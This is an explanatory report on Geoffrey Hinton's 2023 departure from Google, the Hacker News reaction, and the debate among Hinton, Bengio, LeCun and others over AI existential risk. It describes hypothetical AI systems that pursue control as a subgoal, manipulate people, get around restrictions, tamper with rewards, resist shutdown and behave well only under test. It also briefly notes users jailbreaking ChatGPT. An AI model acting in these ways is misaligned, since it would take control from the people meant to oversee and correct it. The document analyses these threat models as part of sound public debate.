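# Hacker News on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI risk, May 2023

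## Hinton's departure and how it reached Hacker News

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist whose research on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data, underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. On 1 May 2023 Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google to speak freely about the technology's risks. Users posted the news the same day to Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator and read largely by programmers and people in start-ups. Warnings about AI were common that spring, but Hinton had contributed several of the techniques the field relies on and had worked for Google until the week before.

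Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. By the 1980s he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he left for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, then the main source of funding for American AI research. His best-known work, also from that decade, concerns backpropagation, the standard method of training a neural network. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to the error in the network's prediction, then adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

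In an interview transcript that paserbyp (2023) posted on 6 May, Hinton says that many different groups discovered backpropagation, which press accounts often credit him with inventing. He says his group's contribution was to show that it could develop good internal representations (useful encodings of the data that nobody had programmed in). They showed this with a tiny language model that had 112 training cases, used six numbers to stand for each symbol, and tried to predict the next symbol in a string. GPT-4, the large language model behind ChatGPT in 2023, is a neural network that learns from much the same task, predicting text, at an enormously larger scale.

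In 2012, Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a neural network that learned from thousands of photos to identify common objects such as flowers, dogs and cars. Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started. Hinton then worked at Google for a decade, part-time according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* gives his rank when he left as vice president and engineering fellow. Sutskever became chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio, who would take his warning seriously, and Yann LeCun, who would reject most of it.

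### The interview

Hinton joined an argument already under way. In March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed this pause letter. Within a week, 19 people who ran or had once run an academic society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, issued a second warning. One of them was Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which was then building OpenAI's technology into its products. Hinton signed neither letter. He told Metz that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit.

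The two men talked at length in Hinton's dining room in Toronto in the last week of April. Hinton had given notice earlier that month, and on Thursday of that week he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hinton would not say what he and Pichai had discussed.

The most widely repeated line was Metz's paraphrase that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work. In the accompanying quotation, Hinton says more mildly that he consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. In the transcript that paserbyp posted five days after the article, he says, "I don't really have any regrets over what I did", explaining that nobody could have foreseen this stage and that until very recently he had thought the danger was a long way off. He may simply regret how the work turned out without thinking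 he chose wrongly, but the record supports no description much stronger than "partial regret". Hinton also told Metz that he no longer gave his old answer to people who asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

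Hinton's most immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could not tell what was true. He also worried about jobs. Chatbots in 2023 tended to complement human workers, but he thought they might later replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do rote tasks. He said it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using the technology for bad things. He has long opposed military AI, and he told Metz that he feared the day truly autonomous weapons became real.

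In the longer term, he saw a threat to humanity as a whole. Researchers usually call this existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The Times article explains the mechanism briefly. AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from the vast amounts of data they analyse, and this becomes dangerous as people and companies let the systems write computer code and then run it on their own. Retellings were starker. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) said AI might get rid of humanity once it learned to read and write code without human intervention, a much more definite claim than any in the Times article.

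Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he told Metz that he obviously no longer thought so. His view had changed the year before, when he came to believe that systems that had learned from much more text were overtaking the brain in some respects. He gave no new estimate in the Times interview, though people who later argued over whether he was right tend to assume that he had named a date.

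He was also pessimistic about remedies. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which threatened Google's core business, and Google was hurrying to respond. Hinton expected this race to become a global one that only some form of global regulation could stop. He doubted that regulation would work, because nobody can tell whether a company or country is developing AI in secret, whereas he thought nuclear weapons were easier to monitor. His best hope was that leading scientists would collaborate on ways to control AI. He did not want them to scale the systems up further until they knew whether they could control them, which is close to what the pause letter asked for. Metz notes that many experts, including some of Hinton's students and colleagues, regarded the threat as hypothetical.

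### Hinton's correction and Google's reply

Hinton disputed one point in the article the day it appeared, in a tweet that Neowin reproduced in full. He wrote that Metz had implied he left Google to criticise it, but that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He added that "Google has acted very responsibly."

The article does faintly imply what Hinton complained of. It reports that he was unwilling to criticise his employer until he had resigned, which encourages readers to expect criticism afterwards. Metz also quoted Hinton as calling Google a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, which leaves open whether he still thought so. In his tweet, Hinton put no such time limit on his praise. The two statements are consistent if he was objecting to competition, which pushes even a careful company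 to release things sooner than it would like, and the rest of the interview supports that reading.

Hinton explained his motive further in other interviews from the same days. He told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, in a piece that Critchlow (2023) copied to a mailing list, that he could not discuss AI safety freely as long as Google paid him. He also said that he was getting too old for technical work that requires remembering lots of details, and that the good things he wanted to say about Google would be more credible from outside it. He was more dramatic on CNN, saying that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports. Unlike a typical whistle-blower, though, he disclosed no secrets and did not accuse Google of wrongdoing, because his warning was about a whole technology.

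Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded with a statement to the Times that did not address any of Hinton's specific worries. He said the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to A.I." and was learning to understand emerging risks while innovating boldly.

### How Hacker News ranks a story

Any user of Hacker News can submit a link, and each submission has its own thread, a tree of comments beneath it. Other users vote submissions up, and the resulting points help to decide which stories reach the front page. The basic rule, according to the FAQ of Hacker News, divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it:

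score = points ÷ (age)^g

The exponent g, called gravity, lowers every story's score as it ages. With g = 2, chosen only for illustration, a story with 100 points after two hours scores 100 ÷ 4 = 25, and a story with 400 points after eight hours scores 400 ÷ 64 = 6.25, so the newer story ranks higher with a quarter of the votes. A story's position does not always reflect its current score, however. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis, found that to save work the software re-ranked a story mainly when it received a vote, plus one of the top 50 at random every 30 seconds, so a story could keep a position it no longer merited for many minutes.

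Users can also push a story down by flagging it if they think it breaks the rules or does not belong, moderators can apply penalties by hand, and separate software demotes discussions that look overheated. The 2013 analysis reconstructed this last penalty as applying to any story with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. The published version of the code multiplied such a story's score by (votes ÷ comments) squared, and the live site seemed to use the cube. A story with 200 votes and 300 comments would keep about 44 per cent of its score under the square and 30 per cent under the cube. The penalty could remove a popular story from the front page within minutes of its fortieth comment. The site still had such a penalty in 2023, though the details may well have changed.

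In *How Hacker News stays interesting*, the programmer James Fisher (2019) describes how his post about conspiracy theories in his family stood at the top of the site for about an hour and then dropped to 26th place. The moderators told him that one of them had penalised the post, the overheated-discussion detector had fired, and users had flagged it. Fisher first suspected a conspiracy, but on reflection he approved, since the aim was to limit the kind of quarrel that such posts attract.

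A Hacker News thread is a poor measure of public opinion. Its participants are self-selected from a readership that works in software and often has a financial interest in it. The site asks people to upvote stories they find intellectually interesting, so an upvote does not necessarily mean agreement, and readers who think Hinton is wrong cannot downvote his story. Users with enough standing can downvote comments, which makes the text of unpopular ones fade. Comments, like stories, are ranked by points and age, so what a visitor sees first depends partly on when people wrote. The software also demotes heated discussions, although heat is a sign that a subject divides people. A thread is useful for seeing which arguments occurred to people and how they answered each other, but not for measuring how many people held a view.

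### The submissions of 1 May

At least two links about Hinton's resignation were posted on the Monday. A Telegram channel that relays Hacker News stories carried the Times article under the newspaper's headline, "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead", and a report from The Verge, a technology news site, as "Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and can now speak freely about his AI concern". The second title is milder than the headline of the report itself, Ricker's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears*. There was probably a third submission, because a list of posts on theteams.kr (2023), which includes some items with Hacker News's "Ask HN" and "Show HN" labels, has "'Godfather of AI' leaves Google amid ethical concerns" for the same date. Someone who read only that title might have thought that Hinton had fallen out with Google over its ethics, the impression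 he was correcting on Twitter.

Hacker News rules discouraged the duplicates. Under the site's guidelines, users should submit the original source rather than a report about it, which favoured the Times over The Verge, and moderators bury reposts of stories that have had significant attention. A moderator explained in a 2014 thread that the site had at times also penalised certain subjects to keep copycat and follow-up stories from clogging the front page. Under the guidelines, anything TV news would cover is also probably off-topic. Hinton was on CNN that week, but there can be exceptions for stories that are evidence of "some interesting new phenomenon".

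No readable copy of the comments or point totals for these submissions has been found, so nothing here attributes a view of the resignation to Hacker News users of May 2023.

Comment counts on related threads give a sense of scale, though they don't show how large the Hinton threads on Hacker News grew. Later that week a leaked memo by an anonymous Google employee, "We Have No Moat", argued that the company had no lasting advantage over open-source AI. Critchlow noted at the time that its thread had 954 comments after about 24 hours and was still on the front page. The Times article on Hinton was also posted to Slashdot, an older technology discussion site, where *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'Godfather of AI', Leaves Google and Warns of Danger* drew 123 comments.

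Hacker News users argued about Hinton again in a thread from about September 2025, part of which survives in a copy. One commenter agreed with Hinton's remark that nobody knows what is going to happen. Another called him a clown because he had once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, whom AI would soon replace, but demand for radiologists had since risen. A moderator asked for substantive points without name-calling.

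## The case for alarm made by Hinton and Bengio

Hinton gave most of his reasons in the days after the Times article, in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 2 May and a talk at the magazine's EmTech Digital conference on 3 May. People who commented on 1 May knew his conclusion but little of his argument for it. He argued that digital networks learn in a way that could make them more intelligent than people, who would then struggle to keep control of them.

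### Why digital networks might overtake brains

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which are just numbers. Engineers can run many copies of one network on different computers. Because the copies have identical connections, a number taken from one means the same thing in all the others, so the copies can divide up the work of learning. Each copy processes different data, and backpropagation gives a small change for each connection. The computers then average those changes and update every copy:

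new strength = old strength + average of the changes from all copies

If training on one copy's data would raise a connection's strength by 0.4 and training on another's would raise it by 0.2, both copies raise it by 0.3. They are then identical again, and each has learned from data that only the other processed.

Brains cannot do this because no two are wired alike. The strength of a connection in one person's head has no counterpart in anyone else's, so people have to pass on knowledge in words. Hinton said at EmTech Digital that teaching somebody quantum mechanics this way is "a long, painful process" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Fortune (2023) quotes his comparison of the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. He also compared a model to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices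 patterns that a doctor who has seen a thousand would miss.

This is the best-supported part of Hinton's case. Bengio makes the same argument in his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (22 May 2023) and points out that developers already train very large networks by pooling what many machines learn. But Hinton's word "instantly" is too strong for the chatbots of 2023. They pooled what they learned during training, and a copy talking to one user did not pass on what it heard to the other copies.

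Hinton's comparison of sizes is weaker. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion, so the brain has 100 to 200 times as many. Yet Hinton said that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than people do. In the EmTech talk he said it knows a thousand times more. Nobody has a unit for measuring what a person knows, so both figures are impressions. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, and Hinton's range was an estimate for large language models in general.

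Even if the numbers are roughly right, they show only that a network can store a lot in each connection, not that it learns more from each example. GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it might know more than a person even if it is a much worse learner. Hinton's answer was few-shot learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from a handful of examples. He argued that people's supposed advantage in speed disappears when they are compared with a model that has already been trained, much as a physicist absorbs a new result faster than a schoolchild. He has a point, but the model's head start came from an enormous amount of data.

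Bengio notes that brains have other advantages. Evolution has equipped them with useful built-in assumptions that AI systems lack, and a brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 training processors needs about a million. But he argues that a computer with merely human-level learning ability would still overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool experience and read the whole internet. This argument makes Hinton's conclusion easier to defend because it doesn't require existing networks to learn better than brains, although it assumes that researchers will reach human-level learning.

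### From capability to loss of control

Hinton's argument for danger depends on AI systems creating subgoals, not just on how much they know. A subgoal is an interim aim that helps with a further one, as finding a taxi helps with catching a flight. In the EmTech talk, he said that people have built-in motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and that AI systems do not. But he expected somebody to give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and thought they would then quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with so many other goals.

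*A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) reproduces a more biological version that he gave Technology Review. He argued that getting more energy almost always helps in biology, so robots might reroute all the electricity to their own chips, or make more copies of themselves. This version is weaker than the one about control, which needs only a system that is good at working out what would help it finish a task. Animals seek energy because evolution weeded out the ones that didn't, and a chatbot has no such ancestry.

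Programs had long reached their goals in ways their designers would not have chosen. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes Eurisko, a 1981 program that learned to play a naval war game. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko's strategies did not involve gaining control over anything outside the game, so it illustrates only the first part of Hinton's worry.

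By May 2023, there was little doubt that people would build systems able to set their own subgoals. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* mentions AutoGPT and BabyAGI, experimental projects that already linked chatbots to other programs to string simple tasks together. It is also plausible that control helps with most goals. But Hinton's argument has a gap after these two steps, because a system with a modest task might gain almost nothing from extra control, and its designers might train it to respect limits. Hinton himself spoke conditionally, saying there would be trouble "if these things get carried away".

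Designers would have to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to reliably prevent this. Hinton said the problem seemed very hard to him, particularly when some people want to build robot soldiers. He did not try to show that it was insoluble, so his conclusion depends on it staying unsolved until the systems are already very capable. That might happen, but it doesn't follow from anything else he said.

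He also had to explain how a computer program could take control if it tried. He told CNN that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. This is thin evidence, because the known examples are animals and people, and in none of them did the less intelligent party build the other, choose its training and hold the off switch. His more specific points are stronger. A system that can program may find ways around the restrictions on it, and one that has learned manipulation from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" could persuade people to act on its behalf. He said at EmTech that such a system would not need to act directly, because it could "get us to pull levers".

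Hinton gave no probability for any of this. He joked to Technology Review that, asked about the chance of some misfortune, an optimist might say 5 per cent and a pessimist 100, while a mildly depressed person would say about 40 and usually be right. He added that he was mildly depressed. The joke was about temperament, and the 40 per cent was not his forecast for AI.

He also had no remedy. He told the EmTech audience that stopping development might be rational but that expecting this was naive, given competition between companies and between countries. For AI weapons, he suggested an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. He was a little more hopeful that countries would cooperate to prevent loss of control, because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them.

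### What was new in 2023

Very little of the argument about control was new, even for Hinton. In 2015, at a Royal Society meeting in London, he met the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence had popularized these worries. Asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He allowed one exception, a baby and its mother, which he attributed to biological hardwiring. Participants in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, brought up the exchange. *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (Shein, 2025) reports that Hinton returned to the exception a decade later, suggesting that developers try to build something like a mother's instincts into AI.

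Bostrom made the subgoal argument before Hinton did. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom describes the argument that a system with even a harmless objective might gather resources and try to prevent anyone from turning it off.

Hinton had come to expect all this to matter sooner. In 2015 the researcher Oren Etzioni told the New Yorker that many of the disagreements came down to time scale, and that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Researchers whom Bostrom polled gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Hinton, who had thought it was decades away, now told Technology Review that AI systems were "very close" to being more intelligent than people. He based this partly on extrapolation, inviting people to compare the systems of 2023 with those of five years earlier and project the difference forwards, which assumes that progress would continue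 at that rate.

A well-informed commenter on 1 May could have known some of this history. The 2015 profile was public, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that Hinton had told CBS News in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Both were evidence against the view that he was a lifelong enthusiast who had suddenly developed qualms. More than two years later, in an interview with Zhao (2025), he confirmed that superintelligent AI taking control was what he had wanted to warn about, though he considered misuse by people more urgent.

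### Bengio's position from March to May 2023

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, moved publicly towards Hinton's position over about two months. He signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post from the following weeks, Bengio says he probably would not have signed a year earlier. His worries at that point were mostly about what people would do. He feared disinformation, concentrated power and companies dropping their good habits in a race. He called the idea that GPT-4 would become autonomous "technically wrong", and distanced himself from much of what "long-termists", who give great weight to the far future, had written about existential risk. But he said that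 somebody might develop dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future, and that researchers should study the possibility.

That was Bengio's published view when the news about Hinton broke. A Hacker News user on 1 May could have cited him in support of slowing down and regulating AI, but hardly for the claim that machines might take over.

The next day Technology Review quoted him as saying he saw no "solid argument" to convince him that there were no risks on the scale Hinton had in mind. He also warned that excessive fear can be paralysing. AI Business called this view "more neutral" than Hinton's. It is neutral about how likely the danger is, but puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger.

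On 7 May he proposed a way to avoid the danger. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, accepts that a system with goals could adopt subgoals such as keeping itself switched on, and suggests building systems that have no goals at all. Such an "AI Scientist" would read observations and generate theories to explain them, each weighted by its probability given the data. A second network could then answer questions by averaging over the theories:

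P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The averaging matters for safety because many theories can fit the same data, and a system that relies on just one may be confidently wrong. If even a few plausible theories predict that an action would do serious harm, the average will show some probability of harm, and people could block any action for which that probability exceeds a tiny threshold. Bengio recognised that the second network could become an agent if somebody used its answers to pursue goals, and that a safe design would not stop other people from building unsafe ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with twelve co-authors, developed the proposal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a version built around training AI to be honest, which he was pursuing as scientific director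 of the organisation LawZero.

The essay of 22 May, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, is his fullest case for alarm. Hinton was among those who commented on the draft, so the two men's agreement by then was not wholly independent. Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He then argues as follows:

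1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people, thanks to its advantages in copying, memory and communication.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does so autonomously.
4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity.
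5. Nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee, so somebody could build a potentially rogue AI once the principles of superintelligence are known.

The fourth step is close to true by definition, because "potentially rogue" means only that a system could do great harm. Bengio acknowledges this, and concedes that people will not necessarily build a rogue AI even if they could. He describes several ways it could happen. In the simplest, someone who wants to kill large numbers of people builds one on purpose. He argues that safety training might not prevent this, since users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

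AI systems could also become dangerous without anyone intending harm. A system told to fix climate change might design a virus to reduce the human population because nobody had specified clearly enough what counted as harm. A system that learns from rewards might find a way to tamper with them, then resist anyone who tried to stop it. Competition between companies and between armies might favour more autonomous systems, even if nobody wanted the overall result.

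Bengio compares misaligned AI to corporations, which society asks to maximise profit within the law and which sometimes lobby to change the law instead. The comparison is less frightening than he intends, since governments have restrained corporations, however imperfectly, with antitrust and environmental rules. He replies that AI systems could be smarter than any corporation and run without human staff. But he does not address the possibility that, by the time anyone can build a rogue superintelligence, people will have other AI systems of nearly the same ability to help them detect and resist it. Whether that would be enough depends on how suddenly the most capable system pulls ahead and whether the defenders can trust their own systems.

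He thought a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be "a good start", and like Hinton, he hoped rival countries would agree to it because a rogue AI would threaten them all. He rejected constant surveillance of every citizen by a world government, which he expected to care more about keeping power than preventing catastrophe.

On 30 May Hinton and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter Obsolete names the two as lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the heads of other leading laboratories. The statement gave no mechanism, probability or date, and unlike the pause letter it did not call for any laboratory to stop training anything. This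 made it easier for people building the technology to sign. The statement is good evidence that concern about extinction had spread to the top of the industry, but it contains no argument for that concern.

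## The sceptical case: LeCun and the critics who put present harms first

Yann LeCun, the third of the Turing Award winners, thought Hinton and Bengio's fear of extinction was badly mistaken. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He agreed that machines would eventually be smarter than people, but he expected this to take many years. He saw no reason why smarter machines would want power or why engineers couldn't make them safe.

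### What LeCun had said by 1 May

LeCun was already making parts of this case on Twitter that spring. His opponents there included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz covered their argument in the LessWrong post *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, and readers quoted more of LeCun's remarks in the comments. In those remarks, LeCun cites Bengio's April post about slowing AI down and treats Hinton's opinion as an open question, so they probably date from April.

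LeCun called it "preposterous" to think that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over. "They would have to be specifically designed to do so", he wrote, and people would obviously design them not to. At worst, he thought, nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them".

One LessWrong commenter distinguished "we will see the threat and stop" from "there is no threat". If LeCun meant the first, he had given a reason to measure the danger carefully and build institutions that can slow companies down. The commenter thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. LeCun seemed to expect plenty of warning, since he described a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to uncontrollable intelligence, as "utterly impossible".

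LeCun was less reliable on what his friends believed. In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton expected AI to kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called human extinction "not inconceivable". Hinton's interviews after he resigned supported Aaronson's reading.

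By early May, LeCun was also saying that the people terrified of human-level AI were "rarely the people who actually build AI models". Some builders agreed. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, told the Associated Press that such fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Hinton had invested in Gomez's company (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). A month later, Andrew Ng (2023, *Existential Risk?*) cited the researcher Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the alarm.

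Neither Manning nor LeCun offered a count, and Hinton and Bengio were awkward exceptions. OpenAI had also written in February that it would operate as if the risks were existential. Even an accurate count would settle little, because most of the field had dismissed neural networks, including LeCun's, for decades.

### What language models lacked

LeCun made his best-known remarks at a press event in Paris on 13 June, so nobody commenting on Hinton's resignation on 1 May could have read them. Around the time of the Paris event, he also explained why chatbots did not impress him. Most human knowledge "has nothing to do with language", he said in remarks that Citi Newsroom reported. He said an AI system could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes. He concluded that researchers were missing something "really big", without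 which AI would not reach even the intelligence of a dog.

Loading a dishwasher requires predicting what a stack of plates will do before touching it, and people rarely write that sort of thing down. A system that learns only from text may therefore be poor at predicting the effects of its actions, and it can't plan well without doing that. This matters to the argument about risk because Hinton's scenario, in which a system works out that more control would help it, requires a good deal of planning. LeCun put the point more technically in 2024, when he listed persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world as things that language models lacked, according to TechSpot.

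LeCun did not expect larger models to fix this. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from later in 2023, he admitted that the models' success had surprised him, but said they were "an off-ramp" on the highway to truly intelligent machines. He thought his biggest disagreement with Hinton was over how smart the models were, which Hinton rated more highly.

If LeCun was right about language models, Hinton was wrong about how soon the danger would come, but the danger could still be real. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubted that language models would reach human-level intelligence. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), he replied that many researchers, including LeCun, were working on other approaches, and that LeCun himself allowed that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. A system also doesn't need hands to be dangerous in the way Hinton described. He feared one that could talk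 people into acting for it, and language was what the models of 2023 were best at.

### Whether machines would want power

In Paris, LeCun called the idea of AI posing a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and "a projection of human nature on machines" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). To explain the projection, he told TIME that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans are intelligent but not social and so have no such desire. Even among people, he said, the cleverest are mostly not the ones who want to lead.

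This is a good answer to the view LeCun attributed to Hinton, that intelligence itself produces ambition, but a poor answer to the argument Hinton made, in which a system seeks control because control helps with some other task. Such a system needs no urge to dominate. The orangutans are also an unfortunate example, because people have driven them towards extinction largely by clearing their forests for timber and farmland, without any wish to rule over them.

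LeCun was equally scornful of the paper-clip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that harms people while making as many paper clips as it can. "That's just insane", he said in MIT Technology Review's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023). Sceptics often add that a truly intelligent system would know people didn't mean it to do that. Byrnes replies that a system could know what people want without caring about it, just as a sociopath can know that murder is wrong.

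The reply shows only that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, not that a carefully trained one is likely to have a terrible goal. One LessWrong commenter accepted that almost any goal is possible but thought this was very weak evidence of danger, because developers might find it fairly easy to give AI systems decent values.

### Making AI safe the way engineers made jets safe

LeCun thought they would. He said in Paris that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. He added that people could always shut an AI down at its data centre, and that if a design looked dangerous, "you just don't build it".

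He outlined to TIME how the engineering might work. Developers would hard-wire a set of objectives, or guardrails, into the system so that it could not produce an output that broke one, even if doing so would help it complete a task. He thought choosing the guardrails would be a problem somewhat similar to making laws for people.

This is the most substantial part of LeCun's case, because it proposes a way to control the goals that worry Hinton. Byrnes thought the design would fail and produce human-level systems that pursued their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". The comparison with law is also less comforting than LeCun intended, because people look for loopholes and legislators close them after the damage is done. A guardrail against harm works only if its designers can define harm in a way the machine applies correctly to situations they never imagined.

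After the jet comparison, TIME's editors added a note saying that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Hinton and Bengio worried about a failure that nobody could learn from. LeCun answered that nobody would send a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. He expected developers to proceed in steps, perhaps reaching the intelligence of a rat first, according to TechSpot's *Godfather of AI says warnings that it's a threat to humanity are "ridiculous"*. That approach would work if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, but much less well if the worst failures require a system clever enough to behave well during tests.

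"You just don't build it" also works only if the decision belongs to one careful person. Hinton complained that careful people might lose the race between companies. Several TechSpot readers raised similar objections, and one remarked that it was "like we did not build the nukes".

LeCun was also relaxed about deliberate misuse. He told TIME that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, had been around for several years without causing floods of disinformation, mass cyberattacks or new pathogens, and he compared such scenarios to the plots of Bond villains. He thought the benefits would outweigh the abuses, as they had with the printing press. But his evidence came from weak models, and he claimed only that "current AI systems" posed no existential risk. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* reports that when he and Bengio argued again on Facebook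 in October, Bengio still based his case on what bad actors might do with much more powerful systems and on systems that try to preserve themselves.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio debated the motion "be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June 2023 (Munk Debates, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the institute behind the pause letter. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

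Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first reported a result of 61 to 39, but the final tally was 64 to 36. The sceptics won because the rules reward the side that gains votes, although nearly two-thirds of the voters disagreed with them. Nobody knows how many people answered the email, and a shift of three points could easily be noise.

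Mitchell and LeCun were sceptical for different reasons. Mitchell thought machines would stay below human level for a long time and that the fears were ungrounded speculation. LeCun expected superhuman AI but thought the danger was comparable to that of an asteroid strike. Tegmark put the risk of an asteroid strike at one in 100 million and the risk from AI at above 10 per cent.

Byrnes thought the two sides had often been answering different questions. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while his opponents said people had to acknowledge the risk to solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread, but that is partly because the fire chief thinks about the danger all the time. The speakers also kept moving from whether the threat existed to how soon it would arrive and what governments should do about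 it. Byrnes wrote that a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would still be an existential threat, even though it was a century away.

### Harms that had already happened

Margaret Mitchell, who is not the Mitchell who took part in the debate, had a different objection. She had led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before companies turned them into products. Google forced Gebru out in 2020 and Mitchell soon afterwards. On 3 May 2023 Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at the company, particularly after Gebru's departure. She said it was a privilege to be able to jump past discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, which were already hurting people, "to worry about something farther off".

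Mitchell has a strong case about Hinton's silence. He said he could not speak freely while Google paid him, and Gebru's treatment suggests he was right, but it also shows that other people had spoken anyway and lost their jobs. Mitchell is partly right about his priorities. Fake images and lost jobs came first in his interview with the Times, so he did not ignore every present harm, but he did not mention discrimination or sexual abuse. Bengio is harder to criticise on this point, since he had warned about biased data for years.

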